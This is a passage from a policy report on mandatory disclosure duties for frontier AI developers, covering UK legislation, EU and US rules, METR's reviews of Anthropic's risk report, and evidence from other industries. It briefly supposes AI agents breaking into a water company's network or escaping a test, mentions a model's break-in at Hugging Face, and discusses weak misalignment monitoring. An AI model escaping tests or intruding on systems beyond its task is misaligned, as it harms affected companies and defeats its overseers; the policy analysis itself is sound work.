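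On 19 October, a week after the announcement, the government tabled an amendment on AI. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, its purpose is to help the government understand how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Ministers would consult industry and set out the detailed duties later in secondary legislation, which Parliament usually examines less closely than a bill.

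The amendment's reach is disputed. In the opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argues that the amendment would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require them to run their own tests. Under this reading, a developer could become a critical supplier because a power company or data centre uses its model. Smith also objects that the government introduced such a broad power late, leaving Parliament little time to examine it.

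According to *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith, the bill covers organisations that provide relevant services in the UK even if they are based elsewhere. This does not mean that it covers every foreign AI developer. The government's description of the bill focuses on essential services and learning from incidents, and the detailed regulations will determine how much a model developer has to do.

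Three hypothetical incidents show where the boundary might fall. If an AI agent shut down the controls of a British water company, the company would probably have to report the incident under the cyber rules, and the developer might have to as well if it counted as a critical supplier. If an agent got into the company's network and left without causing damage, the duty to report would depend on whether the new regulations cover near misses. If an agent escaped from a test in California and posted messages on a small website, the British rules would probably not apply, because the incident would not have affected an essential service.

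Even a broad version would be narrower than a disclosure duty on frontier developers. Officials could learn about accidents in important industries, but a company would not necessarily have to reveal a model's capabilities, explain why it released the model or tell the public anything. When announcing the measures, Narayan said the government would "legislate wherever necessary".

### Jonathan Reynolds's case against a testing law

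On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests before a model's release. In a BBC interview he said that no single country could pass such a law on its own, and that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it tried. He added that having rules with no one to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules (Constantin (2026), *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*).

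His remarks came a day after Blaise Metreweli, head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, had called for developers to give independent researchers access to their models before release. She compared this with safety assessment in aviation and medicine, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Reynolds accepted that powerful models create security risks, but argued that Britain also needs those models to defend itself. Byrne answered that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

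Reynolds is right that the most important developers are mainly foreign. The committee itself says that companies in the United States and China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. It also warns that Chinese open-weight models are easy to adopt and difficult to control once released. A British testing law could not recall copies already downloaded. But "no one to regulate" is an overstatement, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there and sell to British customers.

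### Would developers withhold their models?

Britain has less bargaining power than the EU because it is smaller. It has about 69 million people, compared with roughly 450 million in the EU, and its economy is around a fifth as large. If a British test would delay a worldwide launch, a developer might launch elsewhere first. Still, New York and Illinois have both passed laws on frontier AI, and their economies are smaller than Britain's. The comparison is imperfect because a developer would find it harder to stop serving one American state than to leave out a foreign country.

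The best available evidence on withheld models is GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which compares EU and UK release dates with those in the United States for 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU (roughly 41) and 7% in the UK (roughly 26). Based on public sources, the paper tentatively attributes 56 of 68 cases mainly to regulation.

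This supports part of Reynolds's argument, since regulation does sometimes delay models. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, told Euronews (2026) that policymakers should take account of this risk. Smith also cites the British figure as evidence that regulatory friction is already slowing access.

The details are less favourable to the business secretary. Data protection law was the main regulatory cause of delays, especially where companies had trained models on personal data, and the study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. The EU had more delays than the UK despite similar data protection laws, which the study attributes to tougher enforcement and slower guidance. This suggests that how clearly a regulator explains a rule can matter as much as whether the rule exists.

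The delays also rarely affected the best models. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on an index of overall capability. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while that model ranked first, although software developers there could use it immediately. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market.

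However, the study ended before the Commission could fine providers under the AI Act, and the Act's rules on models applied for only ten months of the study period. The study therefore cannot show how companies will react to stronger enforcement. It also provides little evidence about compulsory testing before release, which Reynolds was rejecting and which the EU does not impose through a government body.

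The strength of Reynolds's warning therefore depends on the type of law. If a company had to wait for British officials to finish testing, every release would be delayed and its rivals might gain, so the warning is a reasonable objection to such a law. It is a weak objection to a law that only required companies to send the British government a copy of the documents they already prepare for the EU, because they would have little reason to leave the market. It is also a weak objection to incident reporting, which takes place after something has gone wrong and need not delay a release.

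### Would AISI lose its early access?

British officials also fear that creating a new regulator could end AISI's early access to American models, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites. Companies provide models to the institute before release and can stop at any time, so it could lose access even if British customers kept theirs. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow.

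Developers do seem to value AISI's tests, and they would lose several benefits if they withdrew. The institute has found weaknesses that companies could repair before release, and Google pointed to its work when British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. AISI's hacking expertise also helps companies judge how dangerous a model could be. Constantin reports that two of OpenAI's tools recently took only five hours to beat the institute's toughest hacking test.

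Yet they have sometimes been willing to do without them, as Anthropic was with Mythos 5.1. Britain also had no AI law in September, when the White House asked American companies to hold models back from AISI. GovAI's study reports that US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models, and suggests that American national security policy may now be a greater obstacle to European access than regulation. Avoiding legislation may help Britain keep the companies' goodwill, but it cannot stop the US government from restricting British access to their models.

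Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI has a chance to show it is valuable for more than its relationships with frontier developers. If it depended less on early access to each new model, the officials' fear would be a weaker argument against legislation.

### When EU law binds British developers

A British company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must follow the AI Act's rules for providers, even though the UK has left the EU. These rules apply wherever the provider is based, so a London company that offers its model to customers in Paris has the same duties as an American company that does so.

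A company that sells its model only in Britain has none of these duties. A British firm that builds a product on another company's model usually has none either, because it becomes a model provider only if it modifies that model substantially. The firm may still have duties under the Act's separate rules for AI systems if it sells the product in the EU or if people there use the output.

The distinction makes little practical difference to frontier developers, since they normally want European customers. Google DeepMind's engineers may train a Gemini model in London, but Google has to meet the EU's requirements when it offers the model in the EU. People in Britain can also benefit from these disclosures, because anyone can read the public summaries of training content and a developer may well give British customers the same documentation as European ones. However, the confidential reports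 go to Brussels, and AISI has no right to see them.

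## What choices go into designing a disclosure duty?

The EU has decided who must disclose, what they must disclose and to whom. British ministers would face the same decisions if they legislated. The EU will have to revisit some of its own decisions, because rules written for one generation of models can fail to cover later ones.

### Which developers should the duty cover?

A law can pick out developers by the computation they use in training, by their revenue or by what their models can do.

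A computation threshold like the EU's can apply before anyone has tested the model, and officials can check the reported figure against the number of chips and how long they ran. But computation becomes a worse guide to capability every year. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed to reach a given capability to a third each year. A model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train in 2024 could be matched with 10^25 in 2025 and about 3.3 × 10^24 in 2026, well below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers can also make a model more capable without a larger training run, for example by training it on a stronger model's output or letting it reason for longer before it answers.

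As computation gets cheaper, ordinary developers use more of it. A developer that used 10^24 operations in 2024 and quadrupled the amount each year would pass the 10^25 threshold in 2026, perhaps with a model far behind the best. Raising the threshold would free that developer from the duty, but it would also exempt more of the small, capable models.

A revenue threshold exempts university groups and start-ups, and covers companies that can afford testers and compliance staff. However, revenue doesn't measure how dangerous a company's models are. A research company can raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before it sells anything, and a company that gives its models away may earn little from them. A fixed threshold also covers more firms as the industry grows, including some with unremarkable models. And if the law uses last year's accounts, a fast-growing developer can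 release a very powerful model while still exempt.

Lawmakers are ultimately concerned with what a model can do, so a capability threshold would be the most accurate kind if it worked. But someone, usually the developer, has to test a model before anyone knows whether the duty applies. Governments and companies would first have to agree on the tests, how hard testers must try to bring out a model's abilities, and what score counts as dangerous. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) see more agreement on thresholds for chemical and biological capabilities than for many others, so a law could begin with those.

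Capability thresholds also become outdated. A test stops being useful once every leading model passes it, and companies revise their own thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for the development of novel biological and chemical weapons. Such changes may be justified, but a law that adopted a company's threshold would change whenever the company revised it.

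These measures work better together. Computation can determine who has to notify the authorities, and capability can determine how much they must disclose. A revenue test can reduce paperwork for small firms without exempting dangerous models. The EU has taken a step towards combining them by allowing officials to designate models below its computation threshold, although officials must first hear about such a model.

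### Should the reports be public?

Publication lets outside experts catch mistakes that a regulator misses. McCaslin and colleagues argue that published evidence also helps governments avoid both too much caution and too little. Developers can also learn from one another's methods, which matters because nobody yet knows how best to test for dangerous abilities.

Confidentiality makes it easier for a company to be candid. A company that expects rivals, journalists and opposing lawyers to read its report will remove anything embarrassing or ambiguous, and ambiguous results are often the ones a regulator most needs to see. Publishing some details, such as a set of questions about weapons with the model's best answers, would also help attackers.

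McCaslin and colleagues propose a compromise for such details. The developer leaves them out of the public report but shares them with an independent body, such as AISI, and the report includes that body's statement about them. Readers learn that someone competent has seen the missing material, though not what it contains. Under the proposal, developers may do this whenever they reasonably believe that publication would be against the public interest. A law would need a narrower rule, because companies could otherwise move most of a report into the confidential part. The independent body would also need to be free to write an unfavourable statement.

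### A fixed template or the company's own document?

A company that designs its own report can explain its reasoning and cover risks that no official foresaw. Anthropic built the misalignment section of its August report around eight numbered claims, the last of which is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. This lets a critic dispute one claim while accepting the others. A form with boxes for test scores would leave out that reasoning.

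With a template, readers can compare companies and see what is missing. STREAM is the most developed proposal of this kind. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and frontier developers, and wrote 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The criteria fall into six groups:

- The report should explain which danger the test relates to and what result would indicate or rule out a worrying capability, and give a sample question with the model's response.
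- It should describe the number and type of questions, how the developer set the marking criteria, and how closely different human markers agreed. If a model did the marking, the report should state whether anyone compared its marks with those of humans or other automated markers.
- It should identify the exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test, and the techniques testers used to bring out its abilities.
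- It should give typical or maximum scores, the uncertainty in them, the number of runs and the results under different conditions.
- It should compare the model with people and describe who they were and how the developer recruited them, or else explain why it made no such comparison and offer another.
- It should state the overall conclusion, what evidence would have contradicted it, how the developer expects models to perform in the near future, and any notable disagreement about what the results mean.

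Some of these details change what a score means. OpenAI tested its o3 model on ProtocolQA, an existing set of questions about laboratory procedures, but changed the questions from multiple-choice to open-ended. This made the test harder and more realistic, but readers could not compare the score with earlier ones unless they knew exactly what OpenAI had changed.

STREAM assesses how well a company reports a test, not the test's quality, so a poor test with a thorough description would score well. Its first version also concentrates on one type of test in one area of risk, although its creators think they could easily extend it to cybersecurity. Outsiders can apply it without a company's help. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), for example, used it to compare three reports that developers had published before the standard existed.

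A law can combine the two approaches by requiring a minimum set of facts in a standard order and letting the company argue from them as it likes. The EU's Model Report already comes close to this, but the EU's Code specifies topics more than format, so two reports may still be hard to compare.

### Before or after release?

Disclosure before release gives officials a chance to object while the company can still change its plans. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters and the developer cannot recall the copies.

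The case for waiting is that a company may still be training the model or adding safeguards a month before launch. An early deadline would then either delay the launch or produce a report on a slightly different model from the one released. Testers already work under intense time pressure, according to McCaslin and colleagues, and this increases the risk of errors. A month after release, the company also knows how people use the model and which safeguards they have broken.

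Lawmakers could set several disclosure dates, asking for a short notice during training, the test results by release and an update some months later. STREAM includes another low-effort measure, in which the developer states how long it gave its experts to interpret the results before deployment, even if that was only two days.

### Should internal use count?

A model can do harm before anyone outside the company can use it, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Internal use can also hide gaps in safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August report disclosed an unreleased internal model, Model 2, that the company does not plan to sell. The report also disclosed that the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping to build biological weapons did not run for eleven months, until April 2026,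 on the platforms the company uses to collect human feedback. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A report limited to the product that customers buy could easily have left this out.

Companies can reasonably object that they create many experimental models and discard most of them, so a separate report on each would waste everyone's time. Internal research is also what they most want to hide from competitors. A regular summary would meet the first objection if it covered only the most capable models in use and what staff let them do. Keeping the summary confidential would largely meet the second. In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an outside assessment of the AI agents they use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies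 redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Four competitors were therefore willing to show an outsider some of their internal use, at least when taking part was voluntary.

A law would still need a trigger to replace release. It could be the start of widespread use by staff, but companies would dispute what "widespread" means.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

A company can fill in every item in a template and still be wrong about its model or leave out a result it dislikes. METR's work on Anthropic's August risk report shows how much readers' conclusions can depend on what they can access.

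On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call the exercise "relatively lightweight". METR had sometimes received more, as in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and obtained five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact parts of it, but it redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions.

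The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement is much less reassuring than "low" suggests, because developers are working to make models more capable.

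The public version of the report omitted some examples that appeared in the internal one. Those examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring, whatever the company's reason for the cuts.

Anthropic had by then agreed to much deeper access. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff would have almost the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, and that it would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

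Two more publications came out on 5 November, both based on extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The public and private versions of the report also described AI's effect on the speed of Anthropic's research differently (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In public, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, it gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly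 two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its central estimate, but did not show how close the estimate was to two or how unsure the company was.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that, even with this access, the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic could therefore keep readers from checking METR's conclusions, though it could not stop METR from announcing them. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This was probably the publication that Liam Byrne complained about to the Prime Minister.

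### Is a reviewer chosen by the company enough?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has granted. Gyges also questions METR's independence. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with staff from some of those companies. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the independence rules for accountants.

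METR's published work partly answers this, since it shows that an evaluator can be close to a company and still criticise it. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version. In October, METR criticised Anthropic's evidence while the company held a veto. But Gyges is right that evaluators lack the authority of a bank supervisor, whom a bank cannot ask to leave.

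Legislation could give reviewers access that the company cannot withdraw, and let someone other than the company decide which redactions are justified. The EU has such access through its power to evaluate models, but it has not announced any evaluations. Under its confidentiality rules, the public still depends on the authorities' judgement.

### Other objections to disclosure

Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Protecting trade secrets, the usual objection to disclosure, can serve safety as well as commercial interests, because rivals who learned how to speed up their research might build dangerous models sooner. This is a good reason not to publish research methods, but a weak one for withholding them from a regulator with a duty of secrecy. A company could also use it to withhold almost any evidence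 about its own progress. A law could require the company to explain each redaction to an official who has seen the original.

The cost to small firms depends largely on where the threshold lies. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10^25 operations then takes:

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 seconds, or about 6.9 million chip-hours

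Training a model at the threshold costs about $14 million. Spending $500,000 on testing and reporting would add less than 4%, which a company able to pay for the training can probably afford. The objection about cost will become stronger as chips get cheaper, because the same threshold will cover firms with much smaller budgets. STREAM includes a three-page reporting template meant to limit the work.

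Another worry is that lawyers will write the reports to disclose as little as possible. They have more reason to do so if the law binds a company to its own published promises, since a vague promise is harder to break. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint of this kind from Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic. Calvin objects that the company has supplemented its Responsible Scaling Policy with a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

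A disclosure duty leaves companies less room to be vague if it asks for facts. A lawyer can soften a sentence about "robust safeguards", but not the number of times a company ran a test or the version of the model it used. If companies must fill in a template, missing answers are also easy to spot. Judgements and forecasts are harder to make specific. For these, a law could protect honest estimates that turn out to be wrong, so that companies have less reason to avoid making any.

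Companies can also choose tests that make them look good. Some have reported results only for models with safeguards switched on, which makes a model seem safer than it would be if someone bypassed them. McCaslin and colleagues also cite companies that tried several versions of a model to do well on a particular benchmark, or compared their models with rivals' outdated scores. Those two practices concerned general ability, but companies could do the same with safety tests. Lawmakers could require a company to list every relevant test it ran and to record beforehand which result would count as dangerous. Only someone with access to the company's records could discover that a test was missing from the list, so the risk of selective reporting is an argument for stronger verification.

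### How the EU, California and New York chose

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table compares both laws with the EU's rules, including the Code of Practice for companies that follow it.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All general-purpose models, with heavier duties for systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations. No revenue threshold | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
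| Audience | Mainly the AI Office. The public gets the summary of training content and, under the Code, short safety summaries where necessary | The public for safety frameworks and transparency reports. The state for incidents and summaries of internal-use risk | The public for safety frameworks. The state for disclosure statements, incidents and summaries of internal-use risk |
| Timing | Notification during or before training, and a Model Report by release, with some extensions. Serious incidents without undue delay, or within 2 to 15 days under the Code | Transparency report before or at release. Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Disclosure statement before developing, deploying or operating a model in the state. Incidents within 72 hours |
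| Verification | The AI Office can demand documents and test models. The Code requires outside evaluation, with exceptions | No compulsory outside audit. Large developers must disclose whether outsiders took part in their risk assessments | No compulsory outside audit |
| Sanction | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

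The main difference between California and the EU is the audience. California requires developers to publish their transparency reports, while the EU requires them to send similar information to regulators (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). But a published report may contain little about safety. The items that Mayer Brown (2025) lists for every frontier developer are mostly product details, such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Only large developers must add the results of their risk assessments.

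SB 53 also covers internal use more clearly than the EU's Act does. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a large developer's public framework must address internal use, although the developer can redact trade secrets and security details. Under the text quoted by Sidley, developers send the confidential summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services. To keep its thresholds current, the law requires an annual review of its definitions. ZwillGen notes that the law also recommends basing future safety legislation on more than computing power.

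The EU has much stronger powers to check reports and punish false ones. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million in the EU, but no more than $1 million for a first violation in New York. For a company of that size, how well the American duties work will depend less on the fine than on whether anyone reads its disclosures.

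## Has mandatory disclosure changed behaviour in other industries?

Mandatory disclosure has changed behaviour in several industries, usually by a modest amount. Organisations that had to publish figures on carbon emissions, pay, drinking water or mine safety then improved them more than similar organisations without the duty. Results are weaker where a company can publish a general statement instead of a measurement.

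The hard part is working out what would have happened anyway. A company's emissions might fall after a new rule because energy became more expensive. Most of the studies below deal with this by comparing the change in a group the rule covers with the change in a group it doesn't. Suppose emissions fall from 100 to 85 in the first group and from 100 to 93 in the second. The estimated effect of the rule is:

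(85 − 100) − (93 − 100) = −8

This method, called difference-in-differences, is only reliable if both groups would have followed the same trend without the rule.

### Carbon emissions of listed companies

Since 2013, British companies listed on a major stock exchange have had to state their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared 24 of these companies with about 100 listed companies in other western European countries between 2009 and 2018. After the rule took effect, the British companies cut their direct emissions by about 8% relative to the others. Their profit margins did not change significantly.

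The study's data are unusually good because they did not depend on the companies' new reports. Factories in the EU's emissions trading system already had to report emissions that outsiders had verified. Anyone could already look up these figures one factory at a time, so much of the effect probably came from putting a single total where investors and journalists would see it.

The main weaknesses are the small number of British companies and the coverage, which is limited to direct emissions at European sites. A company could therefore have improved its figures by moving production elsewhere or buying electricity it used to generate. The size of the effect is also uncertain. An earlier draft by Downar and colleagues estimated it at 14–18%, and *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) put it at about 16%.

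Witney (2026) reviewed the British studies in *Do Climate Disclosure Mandates Help Decarbonise the Economy?* and concluded that they suggest, but do not prove, that mandatory disclosure led companies to cut emissions. Researchers still do not know whether companies were responding to investors, finding ways to save money or protecting their reputations. Witney also thinks companies probably made the easiest cuts first, so the same rule may not produce further cuts every year.

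The 2013 rule did not cover emissions from suppliers or from customers' use of a company's products. These emissions are on average 11.4 times as large as those from a company's own operations and purchased energy, according to a figure cited in *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains*. There is little evidence on whether disclosure rules reduce them.

### The gender pay gap

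Since 2018, employers in Great Britain with at least 250 staff have had to publish the difference between men's and women's average pay. Blundell, Duchini and colleagues (2024), in *Pay Transparency and Gender Equality*, compared employees of firms just above the 250-person threshold with employees of firms just below it, from 2013 to 2021. In the larger firms, women's hourly pay rose by 3 percentage points relative to men's. The gap had been 16% of men's pay, so it shrank by about a fifth:

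3 ÷ 16 ≈ 19%

But the gap closed because men's pay grew more slowly, while women's pay did not rise significantly. The rule worked if its purpose was to make pay more equal, but it did little to raise women's pay. A company can improve a ratio by changing either number, and lawmakers may care which one it changes.

The estimate is based on people who stayed with the same employer. When the researchers included the effects of staff joining and leaving, the change was smaller and statistically insignificant. The estimate also may not apply to much larger employers. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Impact of Mandatory Gender Pay Gap Disclosure in the UK* (2021) describes a study of the first two years of published figures, which found that the pay gap narrowed by only 0.41 percentage points in firms with 250–499 employees and did not improve in larger ones.

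The average gap that employers reported fell only slightly, from around 14% in the first year to 13% five years later, so finding the effect required a comparison with firms outside the rule.

The rule was much more successful at getting companies to publish. In a survey before it took effect, only 3% of firms had made their pay gap public. By 2020 the enforcement body considered every firm covered to have complied. It can seek unlimited fines against a company that publishes nothing, but there is no penalty for having a large gap. Blundell and colleagues also found signs that public attention mattered, since firms that had spent more on advertising before the rule seemed to respond more strongly.

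### Drinking water

American water suppliers have had to give customers an annual report on water quality since the late 1990s, which must list any breaches of the legal limits. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They compared large suppliers, which had to post the report to every household, with smaller ones that did not have to. Posting the reports reduced the large suppliers' violations by 30–44%, and the more serious health violations by 40–57%.

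This comparison covers only one state, and it could mislead if large suppliers were improving faster for other reasons. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, therefore repeated it nationally with data from 1990 to 2001, matching suppliers that had similar characteristics and past violations. They estimated that disclosure reduced health-related violations by about a third, and that the reduction lasted at least four years. The requirement to disclose had more effect than the way suppliers delivered the report. However, the national data are also flawed, as government auditors estimated that states correctly reported only 76% of health-related violations to the federal regulator.

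Customers could hardly have caused the improvement by switching, since nearly every supplier is a local monopoly. In *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, Bennear and Olmstead thought political pressure was the most likely explanation. They doubted that suppliers had learned anything from the reports, because suppliers already had to monitor their water and notify the state. In the national study, however, suppliers' responses did not vary with their customers' income or politics, and Baker and colleagues concluded that internal learning was perhaps the most likely cause. They had no data on what suppliers changed, so neither explanation is established.

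### Mine safety

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. Congress responded by requiring mine owners that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, to include their safety records in their financial reports. The same information was already on a government website. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) uses data from 2002 to 2013 to compare these owners' mines with mines whose owners do not report to the SEC.

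Safety citations, which inspectors issue for rule violations, fell by 11% relative to the other mines, and injuries fell by 13%. The injury figure matters because citations might have fallen only because inspectors became more reluctant to cite a company once they knew that investors would see the citation. The safety improvements also lowered productivity in coal mines, which added labour costs of about 0.9% of revenue.

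Disclosure seems to have changed mine owners' behaviour partly through pressure from investors, rather than from the miners at risk. Owners must file a separate notice within four business days if an inspector issues an imminent danger order. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much after such a filing as when the order appeared only on the government website.

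The study's main weakness is that the disaster itself may have frightened SEC-registered owners more than others. To check for this, Christensen and colleagues examined an earlier mine-safety law that also followed fatal accidents but applied to every mine. Both groups of owners had responded to that law in the same way, which weakens the objection.

### When only the figure improves

A duty to publish a number gives an organisation a reason to improve the number, which may not solve the underlying problem. Baker and colleagues cite earlier research in Massachusetts which found that some water suppliers took samples strategically to avoid recording a violation. Suppose a supplier breaks a rule if more than 5% of its samples contain bacteria. If 3 samples out of 40 do, the share is 7.5% and the supplier has to disclose a violation. If it takes another 20 samples where it expects clean water,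 the share becomes:

3 ÷ 60 = 5%

The violation disappears without any change in the water. Checking for this across the country would have meant going through paper records for more than 46,000 suppliers. Baker and colleagues did test for another trick, in which suppliers use more disinfectant to kill bacteria and leave higher levels of harmful chemicals in the water, but found no evidence of it.

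The people who produce a score can also distort it. Christensen and colleagues describe research in which restaurant hygiene inspectors became more likely to award scores just above a grade boundary once they knew customers would see the grade.

### Reports with little to compare

The UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 shows that a disclosure duty can be weak when it requires only a narrative. Businesses with a turnover of at least £36 million must publish an annual statement on what they have done to keep slavery out of their operations and supply chains. A company can comply by stating that it has done nothing. The Act suggests topics but requires no particular measurement, and the government's only remedy for a missing statement is to ask a court to order one. An independent review for the government estimated in 2019 that about 40% of eligible companies were not complying at all, a much worse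 record than under the pay gap rules.

Published figures do not always help readers judge a company's behaviour. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report regularly on how they moderate content, including how many items they remove. If removals double, a platform may have become better at finding illegal material, or it may carry more of it. Platforms now use a common template, which makes their reports easier to compare, but to tell which explanation is right, readers would also need to know how much illegal material people still saw.

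AI incident reports have the same problem. A developer that reports ten incidents may have worse models than a rival that reports two, or it may have searched for incidents more thoroughly.

### The conditions for success

Fung and colleagues describe an action cycle in which readers respond to disclosed information and companies then respond to readers. They found that disclosure policies are often ineffective or even counterproductive because the information is incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to its intended users. They argue that a successful policy must be accurate, stay ahead of companies looking for loopholes and, above all, serve ordinary citizens. Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006), in *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies*, add that the information must become part of the everyday decisions of both readers and companies. A hygiene grade in a restaurant window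 does this well, because people see it while deciding where to eat and the owner soon notices if they walk past.

Readers also need a real choice. The Transparency Policy Project, which Fung, Graham and Weil direct at Harvard, lists a lack of choice among the main obstacles, along with people's limited attention and companies that game the system.

Some scholars think these conditions are so rarely met that lawmakers should stop relying on disclosure. According to Bubb's review, the legal scholars Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that mandated disclosure has repeatedly failed. In their view, it assumes that people want to make all their important decisions themselves, and carefully, when most would rather avoid deciding.

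This objection is strong against long documents written for consumers, but weaker against the mine and water rules. Most mutual fund managers can handle a safety filing, and water customers had almost no decision to make. Those cases suggest that disclosure can change an organisation's behaviour even when the reader is neither a customer nor the person at risk, as long as the organisation cares how that reader will react. They also leave open the possibility that some organisations improve even if nobody reads what they disclose.

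### Does frontier AI meet these conditions?

The lack of comparable measures is the weakest point of AI disclosure. Downar and colleagues note that greenhouse gases are unusually suitable for disclosure because companies can measure them physically, agree on what to include and add them into one total. AI risk has no equivalent of a tonne of carbon dioxide, and each developer still measures it differently. An employer can calculate its pay gap the same way for ten years, but a developer's results from two years ago may be of little use in assessing its current model.

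Some facts about AI developers are easier to count, such as how many days outside testers had before a release or how long a company took to report a security breach. But these figures are easy to game. A company could give testers four weeks with a model but too little computing power to use the time well.

AI developers' customers can switch more easily than a household can change its water supplier. A business can often move from one developer's model to another's, although it has to adapt its software and repeat its tests. Customers are most likely to leave over problems that affect them directly, such as a model that deletes files or leaks data. The risk that a model might help a stranger make a biological weapon gives them less reason to leave, particularly if that model is also the best at their work. As in mining, disclosing such a risk would change developers' behaviour only if someone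 other than the people at risk cared about it.

Reports on AI can be frequent enough for readers to use them routinely in their decisions. For the most capable models, the EU's Code of Practice normally requires updates twice as often as water suppliers and employers have to report. But only the AI Office receives these updates in full, so outside readers may have no regular information to use.

Harms from AI are much less visible than harms in the other industries. Miners know when they have been injured, but if an AI agent gets into another company's computers, the victim may not notice or may not know whose agent it was, as the RubyGems case showed. If investors and customers never hear about an incident, they cannot react to it.

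Finally, the developer has to notice how readers react and respond. This is plausible for published reports, since there are few frontier developers and each has reason to follow what customers and journalists write about its rivals. For a confidential report, the only outside reaction comes from officials. The AI Office would have to do what investors did in mining: read each report promptly and make the company expect consequences if the report is poor. That would be demanding for the unit responsible, which has a few dozen people.

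### Rare and severe harms

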